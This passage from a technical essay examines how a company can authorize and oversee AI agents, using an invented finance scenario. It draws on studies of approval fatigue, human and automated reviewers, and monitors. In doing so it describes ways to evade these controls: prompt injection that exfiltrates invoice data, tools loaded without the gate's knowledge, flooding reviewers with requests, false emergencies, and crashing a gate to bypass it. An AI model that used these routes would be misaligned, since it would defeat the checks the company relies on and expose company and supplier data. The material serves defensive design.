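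A permission can stop being appropriate even when the agent stays the same. If C moves from checking November's tax to filing the return, a mistake becomes much harder to undo. A fingerprint of C would not detect the new task, so the envelope also has to cover changes of task.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove what they call non-amplification: changes to an agent cannot give it protected effects outside every ceiling that a person has granted. The result depends on these assumptions:

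- Every protected effect comes from an action that the gate has allowed.
- The gate never underestimates what C can do, even after C has changed.
- The gate allows an action only if it passes every check under one valid permission. It cannot combine parts of two.
- An agent passes on no more authority than it holds, and the chain of delegation is finite.
- No agent can alter the gate or its records.

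In outline, the proof is a chain of sets. An action's real effects lie within those the gate has verified, which lie within the authority in use, which lies within the ceiling:

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P_t ⊆ B.

Delegated authority lies within that of the agent that delegated it, so the same reasoning leads back to a person's grant.

The theorem does not guarantee that the finance manager would accept C as it is now, or that C's actions serve her purpose. It also does not rule out leaks through a combination of permitted effects, such as reading the audit notes and then writing to a supplier.

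The assumption about underestimating C is the hardest to meet. Suppose C has permission to run a local test of its tax calculations. An engineer adds a tool that sends test results to an outside server, and C loads it without notifying the gate. The gate's checks work correctly but use outdated information, so the gate still treats the test as local and allows it. C can then send data out any number of times. Before relying on this model, a company should find out whether its gate is notified of such changes at all.

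### Agent C after three changes

Suppose first that the company upgrades C's language model. C's permissions stay the same, so B still limits what C can do, but the new model may read invoices differently or follow hidden instructions more readily. The envelope might permit updates from the same provider if C passes tests that it cannot influence. A model from a different provider would need the manager's signature. Neither rule helps if the provider changes the model without telling anyone.

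If the company instead gives C a network tool for looking up tax rates, C can send data to outside servers. That effect is outside B, so the gate should block it even if the envelope permits new tools. If the envelope doesn't permit them, the gate suspends C altogether. The manager could sign a new certificate that allows queries to one named tax service and nothing else. She may need to sign another if the service later changes what it does behind the same interface.

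If C starts a helper to read credit notes, attenuation keeps the helper's authority within C's. Zhang and Zhang also limit that authority to what the smaller task needs, here, reading the credit notes for the current invoices. Certificate 417 does not provide for such a helper, so the finance manager would have to sign either a certificate for it or a rule that covers it. A helper run by another firm would need its own certificate, as D does.

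If an engineer restores last month's version of C, its fingerprint may match an older certificate that nobody withdrew when the new one replaced it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* treats each generation of an agent as a separate holder of authority, but all generations draw on one allowance. The company could do the same by withdrawing the old certificate whenever it signs a new one and keeping one spending count across all versions.

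### Signing again or letting the old signature stand

Suppose the company changes C 60 times in a quarter, with 50 corrections to its instructions, seven model updates from the same provider, two new tools and one new helper. If the certificate requires an exact match, the finance manager has to sign 60 times, or nearly once every working day, and she would probably stop reading the requests carefully. If her original signature covers every later version, she doesn't have to sign again, but by the end of the quarter the company is relying on her assessment of a version that has since been changed 60 times.

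An envelope that permits the corrections and the model updates would leave her with three signatures. But an edit labelled a correction could also make C copy its tax reports to a supplier. Permitting corrections is safe only if someone other than C decides which edits count as corrections. For instance, an engineer could review each edit and confirm that C still gives the right answers on a set of test invoices. The engineer then shares responsibility with the manager, and the record should name both.

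Small changes can also add up. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a permitted software addition and a permitted configuration edit together open a route to the network. They call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves unsolved. An expiry date limits this drift. When certificate 417 expires at the end of February, the manager can assess all of C as it stands, rather than only the latest edit.

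For C, it seems best to require a new signature for new tools, helpers and providers, and to let an envelope cover reviewed corrections and tested updates. This judgement is not based on data. Zhang and Zhang offer a theoretical model and have not yet measured how often agents outgrow their permissions or how often an envelope would stop a harmless change. They also give no general method for choosing B.

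A change outside the envelope has to suspend the certificate, but the suspension can take effect as slowly as any other withdrawal. If C holds a five-minute token when an engineer installs a new model, the new C could make 600 ledger calls under a signature given for the old one. The company can avoid this by revoking C's tokens and settling its unfinished jobs before the upgrade.

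## How well people judge the requests they approve

An envelope that permits reviewed corrections and tested updates would cut the finance manager's signatures from 60 a quarter to three. That helps only if she judges those three requests well, because a human gate adds little if approvers rarely notice mistakes.

The relevant experiments had people approve single actions or review an agent's work, but none asked anyone to admit an agent. The results are mostly discouraging, although they suggest that the information on the screen makes a real difference.

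### The same request on four different screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that are dangerous because of earlier steps. In their main example, an agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to share only the totals with an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

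The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each of four interfaces:

- a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action;
- an exact prompt, which adds the precise details of the call;
- a log, which adds the user's original instruction and every earlier event in order of time;
- the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contains the same facts as the log but arranges them around the consequence of the action.

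In the invoice example, the ledger shows the user's instruction verbatim and the exact transfer. Above the buttons, the reviewer can read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and she can open the events this statement is based on. The ledger does not show whether the transfer breaks the rule.

Each volunteer decided on six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones, which gives 960 decisions in all.

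| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging that information better is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for the task, the length of the workflow and differences between people, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which includes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they call the results exploratory. They also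 don't report assigning people to interfaces at random.

The ledger did not change how often volunteers approved violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such violations with either interface. This is a bad sign for composed workflows, where such chains are common.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a manager would normally see. If only 100 requests in 10,000 were unsafe and people behaved as the volunteers did, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals and cause about 578 more refusals of legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile for payments but not for routine file changes. In practice, people would probably behave differently, because they become less watchful when almost every request is harmless.

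All 960 decisions concerned single actions. A manager who signs a certificate has more time than the volunteers took, but her task is harder because she has to foresee what an agent might do over the next three months, rather than work out what it has already done.

### What the automatic monitor caught

In their study of volunteers, Hossain and colleagues assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. Software would have to produce those statements in real use, so the team tested that software separately, without human reviewers. The software is a monitor that records each call, tracks which files came from which, and compares the calls' combined effect with the user's rule. It classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

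The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classed six as unknown. It raised false alerts on five of 120 legitimate actions and classed two more as unknown.

The researchers then used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Attack runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 52 of 120 to six with one small language model, and from 58 to seven with another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

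The monitor depends on complete records. When some records were missing, it detected 63.8% of the violations that involved earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate runs. The invented company would always have this problem with D, because it has no record of what happens inside the currency firm.

The monitor and the volunteers faced different cases, so these figures don't show which judged better. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block what it can recognise and leave the unknowns to a person, who is told what evidence is missing. That seems sensible, although it leaves people with the hardest cases.

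### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked for the causes of 290 publicly reported problems in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, which some call "YOLO mode". In 31, including a few of those 80, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

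In most of the 105 reports, the user had already given up judging requests rather than misjudged one. Zhong and colleagues explain that users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often this happens, because people publicise a wiped disk but rarely mention a prompt that prevented one. Bad review was also seldom the only fault. The software around the agent contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, and the language model's mistakes contributed to those in 168.

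*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may well be higher. Most said they took more care when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Familiarity was the main thing that made them less careful. This is a concern for renewals, because the finance manager's fourth certificate for C will look much like her third.

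### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. The approval rate alone doesn't show how well people judge requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe.

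The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well a reviewer judges requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of real requests, even though it doesn't tire as a person would. It also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex was about to overstep.

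Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires planting requests they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

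Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default in its own product. Its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The apparent decline over a session may be partly due to people who click quickly getting through more requests.

Even so, fatigue within a session can explain only the fall from 17% to 5%, not why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may have brought the habit of approving requests from their daily work, and others may not have recognised the danger. A manager who signs three certificates a quarter would avoid the fatigue of a long session but might still have either problem.

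### Whether rarer decisions are better ones

Supporters of human gates can reply that someone signing a certificate decides rarely, with better information and without an agent waiting, unlike someone answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make a related argument from the history of web browsers. Most people once ignored browsers' security warnings, but they heeded them more often after designers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask people to approve actions as they arise, and they would like systems to ask only about the risky ones. Their position paper does not include a user study.

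Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People are evidently reading the plans. But they may reject a plan because they would rather do the task another way, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. In this preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

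One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Every action | Model clears some | Rules set first |
|---|---|---|---|
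| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Oversteps approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The groups that received fewer requests did not judge them better. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overstepping than the group that decided on everything. The comparison in the last row is exploratory. People with rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask".

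Yan did not set out to isolate the effect of fewer requests, and the three designs differ in other ways too. Participants made eighteen decisions in about two minutes, too few to tire them, so the rules had little fatigue to relieve. People who had set rules may have assumed the rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, though the study doesn't establish this. Yan also recruited some of that group later, without random assignment.

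Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was already at work. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 oversteps they applied to. A certificate that lets D buy exchange rates "with approval each time" puts off the decision in the same way. If the finance manager already knows she doesn't want D to spend money, she should leave the permission out.

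Better information doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. They were often highly confident while missing the subtle defects. Some made only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster and felt more confident when a display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

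The reply is plausible but largely untested. None of these studies varied only how often people had to decide, and none reproduced the weeks that might pass between certificates.

### What the signer of C's certificate should see

Hossain and colleagues built their ledger on four principles: repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state the combined consequence and let the reviewer check every claim. Their experiment covered only actions, so it is a guess that these principles also work for certificates. The finance manager's screen for certificate 417 might contain the following.

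| Part of the screen | Entry for certificate 417 |
|---|---|
| Her own rule, word for word | "No outside firm may learn which suppliers we pay" |
| Exact permission | This version of C may answer calls from A, read the ledger entry for each invoice and send D the currency, date and amount |
| Changes since she last signed | C could not call D before |
| Combined effect | Text written by a supplier can influence C, which can read that supplier's ledger entry and send three facts to the currency firm |
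| Unknown | Whether D keeps the facts or passes them to other agents |
| Cannot be undone | Withdrawing the certificate will not recover facts already sent |
| Choices | Sign, sign without D, or refuse |

The company's own software should fill in the permission and the changes from its records, because C or its developer could leave something out. The line on changes is meant to counter familiarity by pointing her to the one thing she hasn't seen before. The option to sign without D follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues that people should be able to refuse one action without rejecting the whole approach. They also recommend showing clearly what the user can reverse.

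The combined effect matters most for the head of audit. Her certificate for calls from B looks safe on its own, so her screen should include a reminder that the currency firm can match B's queries with the amounts and dates it already has from A. Without that reminder, she would have to compare two certificates and think about the order of the calls, the same sort of reconstruction that volunteers with the log had to do.

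One sentence may still not be enough, because this consequence passes through several agents and the ledger gave no advantage with chains of that length. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. For the head of audit, either could show the route from A through C to D, the route from B through C to D, and the two deliveries that the currency firm could match.

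If the software omits the second delivery from its summary, the screen will still look complete, and the head of audit may be more willing to sign than if she had seen no summary. Each statement should therefore link to the certificate or record that supports it. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when a summary is wrong, and they recommend studying this next.

### Testing signers with planted errors

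In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks test the people who approve agents' actions. The bank would occasionally insert a proposal with an important error, block it even if the reviewer approves it, and record how many of these proposals reviewers catch. It would also track how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If the records show reviewers approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would no longer classify the agent as one that has a person approve every important action.

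The invented company could test its signers in a similar way. Once a month, each would receive a flawed certificate among the real ones. One might let C read the audit notes while working for A, and another might cover a version of C with an extra network tool. The register would have to block activation of a planted certificate even if somebody signed it. Signers should know that there are tests, but not when. The company should also count how often they refuse sound certificates, since a signer who refused everything would catch every planted error.

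Signers' accuracy is hard to measure mainly because they decide so rarely. If the finance manager catches nine of 12 planted errors in a year, her measured rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%, which is too wide to tell a good signer from a poor one. With 20 signers and the same rate, the company would have 240 results and an interval of roughly 69% to 80% for the group. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

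More frequent tests would give more precise results but change the behaviour they measure. With three real requests and three planted ones each quarter, half of the finance manager's requests would contain a deliberate error, so she would probably read them more carefully than usual. The company might welcome that, but it could rely on the measured rate only while the tests continued.

Planted errors also cover only mistakes that somebody at the company has thought of. If nobody had realised that the currency firm could match amounts and dates, no test would include that risk, and a signer could score perfectly and still miss it.

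Decision times are easier to collect and don't require planted errors. A signer who approves a full page in four seconds can't have read it, but a long decision time proves much less. The volunteers in Hossain's study took longest with the log, yet approved more unsafe requests with it than with the ledger.

If signers still miss most planted errors after the company improves the screen, the company should stop counting their signatures as a check on the agent. The signatures would still record who is responsible for each decision, but protection would have to come from narrow limits and automatic checks, or from a signer who knows the agent better.

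## How much delay a gate adds and how it can be shortened

Narrow limits and automatic checks also add less delay than a signer. Software can check a call in milliseconds, while a person may take several hours to notice the request and half a minute to decide.

For calls made one after another, the average delay is

T = Σ [tᵢ + pᵢ(wᵢ + dᵢ)],

where, for call i:

- tᵢ is the time the software takes to check it;
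- pᵢ is the chance that the gate needs a person;
- wᵢ is how long the request waits before that person starts reading it;
- dᵢ is how long the person takes to decide.

Suppose the month-end run makes 1,000 gated calls and each check takes 12.4 milliseconds, the median that He and Yu (2026) report in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*. Two of the calls also need approval from the finance manager, who starts reading each request after ten minutes and decides in 33.2 seconds, the median for volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' ledger. The checks add 12.4 seconds, and the two requests add 21 minutes. Doubling the speed of the checks would save about six seconds, whereas avoiding one request would save more than ten minutes.

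The average delay can mislead when long waits are rare. If one run in 100 stops at 2 a.m. and waits until 9 a.m. for the manager's approval, it loses seven hours and the other 99 lose nothing, yet the average is 4.2 minutes per run.

When calls run in parallel, the total delay is that of the slowest branch. Running them in parallel saves less time if the same person must approve every branch, because the requests then wait in one queue.

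### Machine time

He and Yu's prototype controls agents that manage cloud servers. An agent proposes an action and gives a reason, referring to servers by code name. The software looks up the real server, checks the action against the company's policy and the reason against the facts, and records the decision. For example, it blocks a request to shut down a server for "high CPU utilization" when the processor is only 15% busy.

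Of the 12.4 milliseconds, the policy test took 6.8, the check on the reason 2.3, the lookup 2.1 and the record 1.2. The software finished 95% of checks within 21.7 milliseconds. These times come from 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of them unsafe, run on Amazon's cloud servers. He and Yu do not report how many requests the software handled at once, and no person took part in the test. They cite a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system, the Open Agent Passport. SAGA's 0.165 seconds per task and the relational overlay's lookup times also include only machine time.

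Heavy use can slow these checks. Wang tested ZeroGate, the local gate for single-use approvals, by writing 4,800 small files to Microsoft's cloud storage. The system requested approval for half of the files when a worker was ready to write each one, and for the rest it obtained signed approvals for a batch beforehand. The times below are in milliseconds.

| Maximum number of workers | Last step before writing, approval requested then (95th percentile) | Last step, approval signed in advance (95th percentile) | Mean total time, approval requested then | Mean total time, approval signed in advance |
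|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 11.4 | 53 | 4,257 |
| 8 | 45.4 | 10.3 | 131 | 1,577 |
| 32 | 334.0 | 9.8 | 484 | 2,013 |

With advance approval, the last step took about ten milliseconds regardless of the number of workers, because the gate only had to check the signature, compare the file with the approved one and mark the approval as used. The total time was longer for every number of workers, mainly because each file waited while the system approved the rest of the batch.

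Advance signing therefore saves time only if the task has to wait anyway. Wang's example is a finished report scheduled for later release, which an approval service can review in the meantime. The approver in these tests was software applying a fixed policy, so the tests did not measure how long a person would take.

### Twelve admissions in one run

Suppose C uses a different outside tax agent for each country, and November's invoices come from twelve countries. If the finance manager admits each agent when C first needs it, she spends 12 × 33.2 = 398 seconds, or 6.6 minutes, on decisions. If she has already signed for ten of the agents, she spends 66 seconds on the other two.

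Both figures are probably too low for three-month certificates, and they exclude the time before she opens each request. If that takes 20 minutes per request and C cannot continue without an answer, the twelve requests delay the run by just over four hours, and two requests delay it by 41 minutes.

### When requests form a queue

Waiting times grow much faster than the number of requests. Suppose one reviewer answers requests for the whole company in order of arrival. Let s be the average decision time and λ the average number of requests arriving per second. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is

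s / (1 − λs).

With s = 33.2 seconds and 60 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 55% of the time and the average delay is about 74 seconds. At 100 requests an hour, she is busy 92% of the time and the average delay is about seven minutes, nearly six times as long.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random, that decision times follow an exponential distribution (many short and a few long) and that the reviewer has no other work. Agents' requests are more likely to come in bursts, for instance at the end of the month, which would lengthen the queue.

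Using the median of 33.2 seconds as the average is a more serious simplification. A few very long decisions raise the average above the median. If decision times followed an exponential distribution, the average would be about 1.44 times the median, or 47.9 seconds, and one reviewer could handle only 75 requests an hour. At 60 requests an hour, the average time to an answer would be about four minutes instead of 74 seconds. At 100 an hour, the backlog would grow by about 25 requests every hour.

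Wang points out that reordering requests cannot clear a persistent backlog, and that always putting the most urgent first can leave others unanswered indefinitely. The company has to send fewer requests or add reviewers. Under the original assumptions, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average delay at 100 requests an hour from seven minutes to 42 seconds. This requires that either reviewer can answer any request, but the finance manager could not stand in for the head of audit.

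A queue of approval requests becomes a problem when a company asks a person about every action, or about every new agent that its agents find while running. A manager who signs three certificates a quarter will never have such a queue.

### Waiting for several signers

Threshold rules add to the wait. *AuthGuard-R*, a design for controlling robots, recommends measuring approvers' time separately from machine time, but it reports no measurements of approvers' time.

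Suppose the company asks three people at once, and each is reachable 70% of the time. Suppose also that their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of ten minutes.

| Rule | Average wait if all three are reachable | Chance that enough signers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.3 minutes | 97% |
| Any two of three | 8.3 minutes | 78% |
| All three | 18.3 minutes | 34% |

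Asking all three in turn would take 30 minutes on average. Availability is a bigger problem than those minutes when everyone must sign, since about two in three requests would have to wait for somebody to become reachable. Real signers are also less independent than this estimate assumes, because they have the same public holidays and attend the same meetings.

*AuthGuard-R* limits the delay by matching the number of approvers to the risk. A robot needs one approver to move along a public corridor and two to enter a restricted area, and it may need more to handle hazardous material.

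### Five ways to shorten the delay

The table applies five methods to the twelve tax agents, with a 20-minute wait for each request and 33.2 seconds for each decision. The rest of the run takes eight hours.

| Method | Delay in the example | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|
| None: ask when C first needs each agent | 4 hours 7 minutes | None |
| Sign for ten agents in advance | 41 minutes | The signer decides without seeing the actual task |
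| Reuse earlier answers for ten agents | 41 minutes | Nobody reconsiders a request that may have changed |
| Approve the whole plan at once | 27 minutes | The signer cannot react to the results of early steps |
| Ask only about the three riskiest agents | 62 minutes | No person looks at the other nine |
| Continue provisionally | None, if the answers arrive before the other work ends | The agents do some work before anyone has agreed |

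**Signing in advance** works better for admitting an agent than for approving single actions. A ZeroGate approval covers one exact request, so even sending a smaller file needs a new approval, and the manager cannot approve sending an invoice that has not arrived. The manager can still assess a tax agent and limit what C may send it before the invoices exist.

The drawback of signing approvals in advance is that circumstances may change afterwards. In one of Wang's tests, the gate sent an old approval back for review after a change of policy. Wang also found and fixed a fault in which the gate read the clock before waiting for its database, so an approval could expire during the wait and still pass. A gate therefore has to check the time after any wait. Unused certificates, signed in case an agent proves useful, also leave permissions that an attacker could exploit.

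A certificate is designed for **reusing a decision**. At 33.2 seconds each, separate approvals for November's 312 invoices would take 2.9 hours of the manager's time, while certificate 417 covers all of them with one signature. Reusing an approval that she meant to give only once is riskier. *AuthGuard-R* would let a supervisor approve a class of low-risk actions for one task, but would tie a high-risk approval to the exact robot, task version and action, with an expiry time. Permission to enter one restricted room, for example, should not cover the others. For C, a stored answer should apply only if the agent's configuration, caller and scope are unchanged.

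**Approving a whole plan** replaces twelve waits with one, although the manager still has twelve decisions to make. She can also see combinations that she would miss in separate requests, such as two agents receiving different parts of the same invoice. But C may not know which agents it needs until it has read the invoices. The gate then has to treat each departure from the plan as a new request, and enough departures bring back most of the waiting.

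**Asking a person only above a certain risk level** reduces p in the formula and shortens the queue for the remaining requests. On the original assumptions, cutting requests from 100 an hour to 60 reduces the average time to an answer by 83%. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks whatever the company has forbidden, then allows whatever it has classed as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

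This protection depends on correct sorting, because no person sees the request if the software wrongly classes an agent as low-risk. *AuthGuard-R*, like Fatmi's system, puts each action into a standard form first, so an agent cannot lower the assessed risk by describing the action differently. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists low confidence as a possible reason to ask a person, along with sensitive data and irreversible operations. Low confidence is the least reliable of these if the agent reports it, because a manipulated agent may report full confidence.

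**Provisional work** lets an agent continue while a person decides, but holds back the results. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a person reviews results before the agent commits them or continues. C could calculate the tax and prepare the ledger entries, but the ledger would accept them only after the manager agreed. If she refused, the company would have wasted the computing time and C would have read some invoices unnecessarily.

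This doesn't work when the first step is the harmful one. C cannot provisionally send an invoice to an outside agent, because the other firm will already have the data if the manager says no. C could instead put those invoices aside and work on the others. The manager may also find it harder to refuse when the whole month-end close is finished and waiting for her signature, though none of these papers tests that.

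I would use advance signing for agents the company expects to need, and provisional work for anything that stays inside its own systems. Risk levels are more useful for single actions than for admitting an unknown outside agent, because the company has little information for classifying the agent.

### Timeouts, and why silence is not consent

A gate's timeout, the point at which it stops waiting for an answer, should depend on how long the task can wait. In four illustrative cases, Huang and Zhou allow 60 seconds for sorting emergency patients, five minutes for a fault in a telephone network, four hours for a business loan and eight hours for reviewing 500 contracts. A queue that takes 74 seconds on average is too slow for the patients, and one that takes seven minutes is too slow for the network fault but barely matters for the loan.

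Wang says that when an approval request expires, the system should postpone the task and notify those involved, reject the task, or pass the decision to someone else, but "expiration must never become automatic approval."

The gate cannot detect why the manager has not answered. She may have no objection, but she may also be asleep or may never have received the request. Without an answer there is also no signature, so nobody has accepted responsibility for the agent.

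Treating silence as consent would also weaken the gate most when it was busiest. On the original queueing assumptions, 1.8% of requests are still unanswered after five minutes when 60 arrive each hour. At 100 an hour, about half are still unanswered, or somewhat fewer if expired requests leave the queue. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests, or by sending the important request when the reviewer is likely to be asleep.

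A company may reasonably let certain low-risk agents start unless somebody objects within a day. A named person should sign that rule beforehand, so that the company relies on that person's signature rather than on the silence of someone who may never have seen the request.

Refusal can also cause problems. If C waits all night for one answer, the company may miss a filing deadline. The gate should send C a message saying that the request has expired and which invoice it affects, so that C can finish the others and report the unfinished one. Without a clear message, C might guess the missing tax rate.

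### Absent signers and emergencies

The simplest way to avoid waiting for an absent signer is to appoint a deputy. The company should name the deputy in advance, give her her own signing key and limit what she may admit. If she used the finance manager's key, the record would name the wrong person. A deputy on call who answers within 15 minutes would cut the delay for the run that stopped at two in the morning from seven hours to 15 minutes. She may know less about the agent than the manager does, so her certificates should expire soon, perhaps at the end of the next working day.

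An emergency may require starting an agent or stopping one, and stopping one should need as few signatures as possible. If the head of audit learns that agent D is leaking invoices, she should be able to suspend it alone, even if admitting it took two people.

Even so, stopping can do harm, particularly with physical machines. *AuthGuard-R* refuses ordinary actions when its checks fail, but a separate policy allows a few emergency actions that people approve beforehand. Under that policy, a robot may stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask for help. The company could give C a similar list, which might let it save its work, stop sending data out and call the deputy.

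Starting an agent in an emergency is harder to allow safely, because anyone who wants to get past the gate has a reason to claim an emergency. *AuthGuard-R* covers attacks that use false emergencies, such as a message telling a delivery robot to stop or return to base. C should therefore be able to report a problem but not declare an emergency.

Wang accepts that an emergency route can be legitimate if it has its own authenticated authority, a stated scope and a record of each use. Suppose D fails on the evening a tax return is due. The company should first look for a substitute that needs no new admission, such as exchange rates it already holds. If there is none, the duty manager could admit a replacement for two hours and let it receive only the currency, date and amount. The finance manager would review that decision the next morning.

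The emergency route also has to be separate from the software's ordinary error handling. If C's calls go through whenever the gate crashes, an attacker can bypass the gate by crashing it. Wang recommends testing this before relying on a gate, by switching it off and confirming that neither the agent, using its own credentials, nor any other worker can reach the protected service.
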